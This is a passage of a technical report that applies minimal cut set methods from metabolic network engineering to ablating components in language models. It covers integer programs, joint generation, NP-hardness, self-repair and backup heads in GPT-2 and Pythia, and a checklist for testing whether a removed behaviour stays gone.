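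They then took the minimal cuts of up to seven reactions that tie the bacterium's growth to ethanol production, and worked out which gene deletions each cut would require. A cut of four reactions could need as many as 13. The deletions also disabled other reactions, sometimes hundreds. Only about 7% of the cuts still met the original requirements.

The other 93% must have failed to preserve the protected behaviour. Extra deletions cannot reopen a flow that the cut has already blocked, but they can easily stop the cell from growing.

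Machado and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the genes to the model. Each gene gets an artificial reaction that supplies its enzyme, and the search may delete only these artificial reactions. Every cut it finds is feasible, as far as the model is accurate, because the model already includes the side effects of each deletion. The search also has fewer candidates for deletion, with 914 genes instead of 1,532 reactions. With the same computing resources, they could find gene cuts of up to eight deletions, compared with seven for reactions.

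The change of unit also affects the number of pathways. A simplified model of the bacterium's central metabolism has 12 elementary modes when the units are reactions, but 11,085 when isozymes count as separate routes.

Neural networks have a similar mismatch when one neuron serves several functions. Functions correspond to reactions and neurons to genes in this analogy, which is not from the biological papers. Suppose either function p or function q can produce the target behaviour, while the protected behaviour needs function r. Removing p and q is an allowed cut. But if one neuron performs p and another performs both q and r, disabling the target behaviour requires removing both neurons, which also destroys r, so no cut in neurons is allowed. The mismatch can also help, because if a single neuron performs both p and q and nothing else, one ablation is enough.

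A finer intervention, such as removing individual edges, can sometimes meet a specification that no cut of whole components can. This is possible in the earlier case, where the protected behaviour needs f, one of a and b, and one of c and d. Suppose that a and b pass their results to c and d for the target behaviour, but that all four send separate signals to f for the protected one. Removing e and the four edges from a and b to c and d then stops the target behaviour, while f still receives everything it needs for the protected one.

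### Partial interventions and costs

An intervention can also raise or lower a reaction's rate instead of removing the reaction. Regulatory cut sets, which Klamt and colleagues review, combine such changes with deletions. In a large model of *E. coli*, this combination could force ethanol production with far fewer interventions than deletions alone. The search is much larger, however, so engineers have to choose in advance which reactions to consider regulating.

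The neural counterpart would be to scale a component's output up or down. In GPT-2 small, for example, amplifying the Negative Name Mover Heads should lower the correct name's score without removing the routes that raise it. Whether this stops the behaviour would depend on how the other heads' outputs change.

When interventions differ in kind, their number is a poor measure of their total cost, so later versions of the cut-set method let the engineer assign a cost to each one. Haus and colleagues were sceptical of this idea in 2008, partly because the costs take a lot of work to estimate, and partly because adding them assumes they are independent. Deleting several reactions together may cost less than deleting each separately.

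In a neural network, any head is as easy to set to zero as any other, so the relevant measure of a cut is the damage it does to other behaviours. This damage is not additive. Among the three edges that Chen and colleagues studied, removing one barely affects IOI, but removing two ruins it. If IOI were the protected behaviour, a search that relied on the damage from single ablations would select such a pair as nearly harmless, so the whole cut needs to be tested for its effect on the protected behaviour.

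*Computational Methods for Modification of Metabolic Networks* (Tamura, Lu and Akutsu, 2015) describes a method that searches for the set of enzymes whose inhibition eliminates the target compounds with the least effect on other compounds, however many enzymes that takes. It also describes a search for the smallest set of deletions that stops production in one network but not in another. A language-model version of the second search would apply one set of ablations to two lists of prompts.

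### Computing a cut from known pathways

If the minimal sufficient subnetworks are already known, the whole specification fits into an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Tamura and colleagues show how to write one for elementary modes. In the version for components a to f, x_a is 1 if the model keeps a and 0 if the cut removes it, and k_a is the cost of removing it. The program is:

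minimise k_a(1 − x_a) + k_b(1 − x_b) + … + k_f(1 − x_f)

subject to

- x_a + x_c ≤ 1, x_a + x_d ≤ 1, x_b + x_c ≤ 1, x_b + x_d ≤ 1 and x_e = 0, which break the five target subnetworks
- x_f = 1 and x_c + x_d ≥ 1, which keep the protected behaviour

If every cost is positive, the solution removes a, b and e. Adding the condition x_a + x_b ≥ 1 leaves the program with no solution, which matches the impossible case.

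Listing every pathway is difficult. Tamura and colleagues report a study in which researchers could list every elementary mode in a network with 328 nodes but not in one with 1,881. Larger networks need a method that finds cuts directly.

### Testing sets and generating both lists

A brute-force search needs no list of sufficient subnetworks. It tests every single deletion, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on until the sets are too numerous to test. Klamt and colleagues calculate that the reactions in a 2,000-reaction metabolic model can form 2.65 × 10¹⁴ sets of five. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 8,400 years. The edges of GPT-2 small can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of five, which would take nearly ten billion years to test at the same rate.

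Joint generation is more economical. It builds the list of pathways and the list of cuts together, using an algorithm that Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published in 1996. Haus and colleagues adapted it to metabolism:

1. Look for a set K that contains no known pathway and whose complement contains no known cut. If there is no such set, both lists are complete.
2. Test whether K can perform the target function.
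3. If it can, remove parts of K one at a time until nothing more can go. The result is a new pathway.
4. If it cannot, everything outside K is a cut. Shrink it in the same way to get a new minimal cut.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose that the known pathways in the five-component example are {e} and {a, c}, and the only known cut is {a, b, e}. The set {b, d} meets the condition in step 1 because it contains neither pathway and its complement, {a, c, e}, does not contain the cut. It passes the test, so it is a new pathway. The set {a, b} also meets the condition but fails the test, so its complement, {c, d, e}, is the other cut.

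In metabolism, the test in step 2 solves a linear program to maximise the flow through the target reaction, then checks whether the maximum is above zero. Nothing else in the algorithm depends on chemistry, so it would work on a neural network if a monotone faithfulness test replaced the linear program.

The method is guaranteed to run in time only slightly worse than polynomial in the combined length of the two lists. An interrupted run is still useful, because everything found so far is a genuine pathway or minimal cut. Berge's algorithm does not guarantee that its results are minimal cuts when the list of pathways is incomplete.

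In practice the method was slow. For *E. coli* growing on glucose, Haus and colleagues needed nearly eight days to generate 18,481 modes and 4,225 cuts. Berge's algorithm had needed only minutes, although it started from a finished list of modes. Most of the eight days went on step 1, not on the tests. Shrinking each new mode or cut takes at most one test per reaction, so the whole run needed no more than about 2.4 million tests. That many might be feasible for a small group of attention heads.

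### Cuts from linear equations

The largest advance in computing cut sets for metabolic networks came from a method that neither lists the pathways nor tests candidate sets one at a time. It uses the Farkas lemma, which states that if a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1.

The five-reaction network from the start of the report shows how this finds cuts. R1 brings in X, R2 exports it, R3 turns X into Y, R4 turns Y into Z, and R5 exports Z. All the rates must be zero or positive, and the target is r5 ≥ 1. The steady-state equations are:

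- X: r1 − r2 − r3 = 0
- Y: r3 − r4 = 0
- Z: r4 − r5 = 0

Adding the equations for Y and Z gives r5 = r3. If a cut removes R3, then r5 = 0, which contradicts the target. Adding all three equations gives r5 = r1 − r2. If a cut removes R1, then r5 = −r2, which cannot be positive. The equation for Z alone gives r5 = r4, so removing R4 also forces r5 to be 0.

Each choice of weights for the metabolites therefore expresses r5 in terms of other reactions, and a cut has to remove those with a positive sign. Together with the trivial cut {R5}, this gives all four minimal cut sets without using elementary modes.

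In general, let u be the list of weights and uᵀN the combined coefficients of the reactions, where N is the stoichiometric matrix. Let z_j be 1 if the cut removes reaction j and 0 otherwise, and let M be a large number. For a network of irreversible reactions, the smallest cut that does not simply delete the target reaction t comes from this program:

minimise the sum of all z_j

subject to (uᵀN)_t ≤ −1, and (uᵀN)_j ≤ M·z_j for every other reaction j

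The second condition allows a positive coefficient only for reactions that the cut removes. A solver can find the smallest cut, add a constraint that excludes it and every larger set containing it, and then find the next smallest.

Klamt and colleagues describe the same idea using a dual network, in which metabolites and reactions exchange roles. The minimal cuts of the original network are among the elementary modes of the dual. Listing all the dual's modes was no faster than the older approach, because the dual network is larger and many of its modes are irrelevant. The speedup came from using integer programming to find only the shortest modes. This method has found thousands of cuts in models of a cell's whole metabolism. It also produced the first complete list of the combinations of up to five reaction deletions that stop growth in a model of that size, and ran about a hundred times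 faster than an earlier method.

All of this depends on linearity. We can add the equations for Y and Z because each is a fixed sum of rates, and they hold whatever the cut removes. In a transformer, an attention head's effect on the output depends on what the other heads have written to the residual stream, so there are no fixed coefficients to combine and the Farkas lemma does not apply.

Even in a cell, a cut derived from equations can fail if the equations are wrong or incomplete. Tamura and colleagues give an example in which deleting any one of several reactions stops production of a compound, because a by-product would otherwise have nowhere to go. If an unknown reaction used up the by-product, a deletion further along the by-product's route would no longer stop production. With a simpler on-or-off model that ignores by-products, the cut consists of both reactions that make the compound.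 This cut is larger, but it would still work if the unknown reaction existed.

Integer programming could find the smallest cut in some small ReLU networks for a fixed list of inputs. A ReLU neuron follows one linear rule when its input is positive and another when it is negative, so one yes-or-no variable per neuron and input can record which rule applies. Another variable per neuron would record whether the cut switches it off. The number of variables grows with both the network and the list of inputs, which would confine the method to very small networks. The method also does not directly extend to transformers, because the softmax function in their attention heads is not piecewise linear.

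### Hadad and colleagues' algorithm

The algorithm that Hadad and colleagues use to look for the smallest circuit in a neural network also collects cuts. It ablates larger and larger sets of components, records as cuts those that stop the behaviour, and tests the smallest set that contains at least one component from every recorded cut. It needs only a faithfulness test, and it skips any set that contains a recorded cut.

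Because the search tries smaller sets first, the first cuts it records are the smallest that exist. This holds even if the test is not monotone, but removing more components may then stop a cut from working.

Finding the smallest hitting set is a hard problem, but existing solvers usually handle it well. The main limitation is the number of sets to ablate. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three neurons. With 31 neurons to choose from in the MNIST network, that meant up to 4,991 sets per image, each requiring a query to a verification program. This search was the slowest of the three they compared. The same limit would mean 497,784 sets for the attention heads of GPT-2 small and almost 6 trillion for its edges.

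Limiting the search to cuts of at most three components also yields nothing when the behaviour is very redundant. In the invented model with twelve equal contributors, the smallest cut has seven components, so the algorithm would record no cuts and its lower bound on circuit size would be zero.

### Turning the search around

Someone who wants a cut rather than a circuit can swap the roles of circuits and cuts in this algorithm. This version follows from the duality and is not in the paper by Hadad and colleagues. It collects circuits and proposes the smallest set that hits them all. If the behaviour survives the proposed ablation, a greedy search of the remaining components gives a new circuit that the proposal missed. Here is one possible run on the five-component example:

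| Proposed cut | What remains | Result | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | {a, b, c, d, e} | Passes | {e} |
| {e} | {a, b, c, d} | Passes | {b, d} |
| {b, e} | {a, c, d} | Passes | {a, d} |
| {d, e} | {a, b, c} | Passes | {b, c} |
| {a, b, e} | {c, d} | Fails | none |

The run ends with a smallest cut after finding four of the five circuits. If the test is monotone, the size of each proposed set is also a lower bound on the size of any cut. For example, once the search has proposed {b, e}, no single ablation can disable the behaviour.

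The same loop can handle protected behaviours. Suppose the last proposal had been {c, d, e} and the protected behaviour needs c or d. The protected test would fail. Restoring components one at a time would show that removing both c and d caused the failure, and the search would add the condition "keep c or d" to all later proposals.

Each failed proposal requires only one greedy search, so this approach can find cuts of seven or ten components without testing every smaller set. It may still need a great many circuits to prove that a cut is the smallest. Klamt and colleagues mention a related method for metabolism that alternates between linear and integer programs and produces both modes and cuts.

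### How hard the problem is

No known algorithm finds the smallest cut quickly in every network. Acuña, Chierichetti and colleagues proved in *Modes and cuts in metabolic networks* that finding the smallest cut in a metabolic network is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known ones.

A short construction, which is not from their paper, shows that neural networks are no easier. Consider a map of towns and roads, and the problem of choosing the fewest towns so that every road has a chosen town at one end or the other. This is a classic NP-hard problem called vertex cover. Build a network as follows:

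- The first layer has one neuron for each town, and its output is always 1.
- The second layer has one neuron for each road. It computes ReLU(v + w − 1), where v and w are the outputs for the towns at its two ends, so it gives 1 only if both town neurons are present.
- The output adds up the road neurons, and the target behaviour is an output above zero.

With zero ablation, a cut has to silence every road neuron, either directly or by removing a town at one end. Removing a town silences all its roads, so it does at least as much as removing any one of them. The smallest cut is therefore the same size as the smallest set of towns that together touch every road. Restricting the problem to networks with two hidden layers, a single input and a monotone test therefore does not make the general problem easy.

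Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study many such problems for MLPs. They distinguish neurons whose removal breaks the network from neurons whose removal breaks every sufficient circuit. They also define robustness as the problem of deciding whether the behaviour survives every ablation below a given size. In this report's terms, this means deciding whether the smallest cut is at least that large.

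Many versions of the search for a small sufficient circuit are provably NP-hard, even in shallow networks. Many of these hard problems are also intractable to approximate in general.

Finding a circuit that works on given inputs is a different problem from finding one that works on all possible inputs. One can check a proposed circuit on given inputs by running it, but checking it for all possible inputs can be intractable. This puts some of these problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Finding a cut that stops a behaviour on every possible input has the same structure, because one must choose a set of components and then verify that disabling them works for every input.

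These are worst-case results. Finding the smallest cut in a metabolic network is also NP-hard, yet integer programming routinely does it in models with thousands of reactions. Real networks may be easier than the worst case, but the solvers for metabolism also benefit from linear equations that a language model lacks.

A minimal cut is much easier to find than a smallest one. Starting from any set whose removal stops the target and spares the protected behaviour, a researcher can restore the components one at a time, keeping each one restored if the target still fails. If the tests are monotone, one pass gives a minimal cut, and restoring components cannot harm the protected behaviour. For the IOI circuit of 1,158 edges, whose removal reduced GPT-2 small to chance performance, this would take 1,158 tests. The final cut could be very small, since removing two well-chosen edges from the full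 model damages task performance more than removing the whole circuit does.

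## Testing whether the cut holds

A computed cut is a prediction that ablating its components will remove the behaviour. The prediction is guaranteed only if the cut was computed from a complete list of sufficient subnetworks, which is rarely available for a language model. Researchers therefore have to ablate the components and measure the effect.

The target behaviour may survive the cut because the search missed a route. It may also stop for reasons other than blocked routes, such as general damage to the model or an unsuitable replacement value. A cut that works now may fail after further training changes the weights.

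### Choosing tests that can fail

A cut could pass a handful of random trials and still fail against a search designed to break it. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested their IOI circuit for completeness. When they ablated random sets of heads, or one class of heads at a time, the logit differences of the circuit and the full model stayed close. But when they built the sets one head at a time, picking each head to widen the gap, they found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

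The result of testing a cut also depends on the test sentences. GPT-2 small solves IOI partly by detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeats the other name, as in "Mary and John went out. Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". On these sentences, the intact model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. Anyone who tests a cut on unusual sentences needs to run the intact model on them first, to avoid attributing to the cut mistakes that the model was already making.

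### Active alternatives and standby components

Suppose a behaviour needs an output of 1, and two units, p and q, can each supply it. In one design, the OR gate of Chen, Yang and colleagues, both units write 1 on every input and the output is capped at 1. In a second design, p writes 1 and q writes 1 minus whatever p has written, so q is a standby component that writes 0 unless p's output changes.

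In both designs, ablating either unit alone changes nothing, and ablating both stops the behaviour. On the intact model, though, only the first design gives any sign that q matters. In the second, q matches a useless unit n, which always writes 0, in its activation, the effect of ablating it, and the output's sensitivity to small changes in it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to prove that a score based on these three measurements, taken on the intact model, cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

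The duality between circuits and cuts still holds. {q} is a minimal sufficient subnetwork in both designs, because the faithfulness test ablates p along with everything else outside {q}, and q then writes 1. A complete list would therefore include {q}. The list is incomplete because using the intact model to choose which components to test excludes q before the ablation that would activate it.

Metabolic theory avoids this problem by assumption. Clark and Verwoerd explain that the first cut-set algorithm relies on the fact that the elementary modes remaining after a deletion are the original ones that avoid the deleted reactions, so there is no need to recompute them.

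Besides parallel routes and standby components, two other things can keep the output up after an ablation. The table shows how to tell them apart:

| What keeps the output up | In the intact model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel route | Contributes to the answer | Contributes the same amount |
| Standby component | Contributes little or nothing | Contributes more |
| Suppressor | Lowers the answer's score | Lowers it less |
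| Final normalisation | Divides the residual stream by its size | Divides by a smaller number, which magnifies what is left |

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. The first well-known case was the set of eight backup heads that take over when the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are ablated. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like Name Movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two mainly copied the repeated name.

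In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model on a different task. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named baseball player plays. They ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred answer.

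In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which lowered the preferred answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

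The model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause, contrary to Wang and colleagues' guess. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

### How much self-repair there is

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text, ablating individual heads in several model families. They compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to that logit:

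self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many late heads showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, and the right answer's score rose when the head was removed. An average over many prompts can therefore hide inputs on which a cut does nothing.

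Some of the repair came from the final normalisation rather than any component. An ablation usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation is especially prone to it. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, zero ablation shrank the stream every time, while replacing the head's output with values from other text shrank it about 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

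Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on IOI into its sources. For a set of ablated heads,

loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − net response of other components − change from normalisation

Ablating the ten strongest name-copying heads of GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Other components contributed 0.51 and normalisation contributed a small remainder, but 0.32 came from reduced suppression, so much of what looks like backup is existing suppression becoming weaker.

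They then compared six Pythia models, ablating enough heads in each to remove the same direct contribution of 0.5 logits. These are the smallest and largest:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Suppression in the intact model | about 1.1 | 0.2 |

The small model repaired slightly more than all of the damage, while the large one repaired about a quarter, partly because it had less suppression to release. The response of other heads also shrank, from about 80% of the remaining loss in the smallest model to about 9% in the largest. For this task, a larger model may therefore be easier to cut than results from GPT-2 small suggest. That may not be true of other behaviours, but a cut tested in a small model still needs testing again in a large one.

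### Standby heads or released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on. They argue that the components that seem to respond to damage were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model, and that removing it releases this opposition.

They tested this on true and false statements in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of values and measured the contributions of later components. They describe each value as a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at 0 it is midway between its values for the true and false versions of the statement, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite version. For a later component r, they propose

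contribution of r = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r and the slope γ_r are constants. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight.

A true standby component should stay flat until the signal drops below some level and then jump. Most components instead followed a straight line. Of the 81 that the key neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted this linear pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

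The dose scale also shows why one ablation value is not enough. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2, the midpoint, removes the difference. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives λ = −2, which is further towards "false" than the false statement itself. On the false statement, the same 0 gives λ = 2 and exaggerates the correct signal. Zero ablation therefore doesn't remove the signal here, and if the behaviour stops, a strong wrong signal may be the cause. Setting the neuron to its average activation is safer, but the average can still miss the midpoint for individual pairs.

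*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect between whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even in an intact model. Scaling the previous layer's contribution up or down changed the correction almost in proportion, and removing it could even make the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output. But this pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads there.

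The evidence suggests that backup components compensate gradually rather than staying dormant until a cut, at least for those studied so far. Gong and colleagues measured the eight backup heads directly and found that they already added 0.57 to the IOI logit difference in the intact model, and 1.68 once the Name Movers were gone. If the response is linear, small changes to a component could reveal which others compensate for it before anyone removes it. But the linear relationship holds only within the range of normal activations, and a large cut goes well outside it.

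### Searching again after each cut

Whichever account is right, the practical answer is to look again once the damage is done. Gong and colleagues take a known set of components S and score every other component u by how much its importance grows when S is missing:

score of u = effect of ablating u with S removed − effect of ablating u with S present

The effect is the size of the change in the model's output distribution, so the method needs no labels for the right answer. With the three Name Movers as S, GPT-2 small has 141 other heads. Scoring them takes two reference runs plus two runs per head, or 284 passes over the prompts.

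A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most closely matched the Name Movers in depth and in how much damage removing them caused. Removing those sets instead of the Name Movers gave 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the model is damaged.

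They also held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs after removing the Name Movers, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But the selected heads match the known backups less closely than these numbers suggest. Ablating them along with the Name Movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of ablating the known backups, and random heads were only slightly worse, at 1.24.

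One round may not be enough. Add a third unit r to the earlier example, which writes 1 minus whatever p and q have written. With p gone, q supplies the output, but ablating q as well still changes nothing because r fills the gap. Both q and r therefore score zero after the first round. Searching for whole sufficient subnetworks gets around this, as the following procedure does. It extends the circuit-collecting loop described in the previous section, and is not a published method:

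1. Ablate the current cut and measure the target behaviour on inputs that no search has used.
2. If the behaviour survives, compute every score again on the cut model, find a sufficient subnetwork that the cut missed, and return to step 1 with the smallest allowed cut that also hits it.
3. Once the behaviour fails, search the remaining components again anyway. If the test is not monotone, a smaller subnetwork may pass even though the whole remainder fails.
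4. Restore any removed components that the cut does not need.

In the example, if we ablate p, the search might return {r}. If we then ablate r as well, the search returns {q}, and ablating all three stops the behaviour. Step 3 matters because components left after a cut can interfere with a working route, as in the XOR network used earlier.

### Cut sets in living cells

Biologists have made some of their computed cuts in real organisms. Klamt and colleagues report successful applications, from engineering microbes to make chemicals efficiently to attacking the metabolism of cancer cells. Synthetic lethal gene pairs are the simplest case to test. A cell survives losing either gene but not both, so the pair acts as a minimal cut of size two for growth.

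Cells are as redundant as the theory would suggest. According to Imielinski and Belta, most single knockouts in metabolism have no discernible effect in the laboratory or in computer models. Their 11,706 cuts for *E. coli* growth are model predictions, but unusually specific ones, since 10,655 of them should stop growth by depriving the cell of one amino acid, threonine. A laboratory could therefore check whether a cell with such a cut runs out of threonine, as well as whether it stops growing.

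The way a cut fails in a cell points to the cause. If the target function survives a complete knockout, the model is probably missing a reaction. Many enzymes have weak side activities, and one of these may replace the deleted step. Regulation cannot explain the survival, because it only determines which of the possible flows the cell uses, and a correct cut leaves no possible flow through the target. But regulation can disable the protected function by keeping the necessary enzymes switched off.

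A third kind of failure develops over time, as the cells evolve. Cells that have lost a useful function grow slowly, so a mutant that recovers some of it can take over the population. In growth-coupled designs, the cell cannot grow well without making the product, so faster-growing mutants tend to make more of it. But if removing an unwanted function slows growth, selection favours mutants that restore it, and a single measurement just after the knockout would miss its return.

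### Whether removed behaviours return after training

Training is the nearest equivalent for a neural network. A cut set describes one fixed set of weights. Further training changes those weights and can create sufficient subnetworks that did not exist before.

The routes can also move during training, without any damage to the model, as they seem to have done for IOI in the Pythia run described earlier. A cut computed at one checkpoint could therefore miss a route at the next. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that the amount of suppression in Pythia models rises and falls over training.

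Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge or a skill, but further training has often brought back much of what the model seemed to have lost. This suggests that the knowledge was suppressed, not erased. Pruned networks can also relearn a lost function with the components that remain. The unlearning evidence applies only indirectly to minimal cut sets, because unlearning usually adjusts weights throughout a model instead of removing chosen components. Still, these results make a test on fixed weights a poor basis for saying that a behaviour is permanently gone.

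If a cut model regains the behaviour much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, the cut probably left most of the machinery in place. If it takes just as long, the model may have had to rebuild that machinery.

### A checklist

- Use held-out inputs, including new templates and sentences chosen to make the cut fail. Report the results for each group as well as the average, because self-repair varies between inputs, and run the intact model on the same sentences.
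- Repeat the test with a second ablation value. If the behaviour stops under zero ablation but survives averages or values from other inputs, the zeros may have added a wrong signal or removed a constant that the model needs, as with the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment.
- Ablate random sets of the same size, matched for depth and, where possible, for the overall change in the output. If they stop the behaviour just as well, the cut has only shown that the model is fragile.
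- Measure the protected behaviours and some unrelated text with the whole cut in place. The damage from single ablations does not add up, and backup heads may do other work elsewhere.
- Search the cut model for sufficient subnetworks, with fresh scores and more than one search method. This is the check for standby components and for routes that interference has hidden.
- Continue ordinary training with the cut components still removed, and measure the target behaviour at intervals. If it returns, the cut held only for the original weights.
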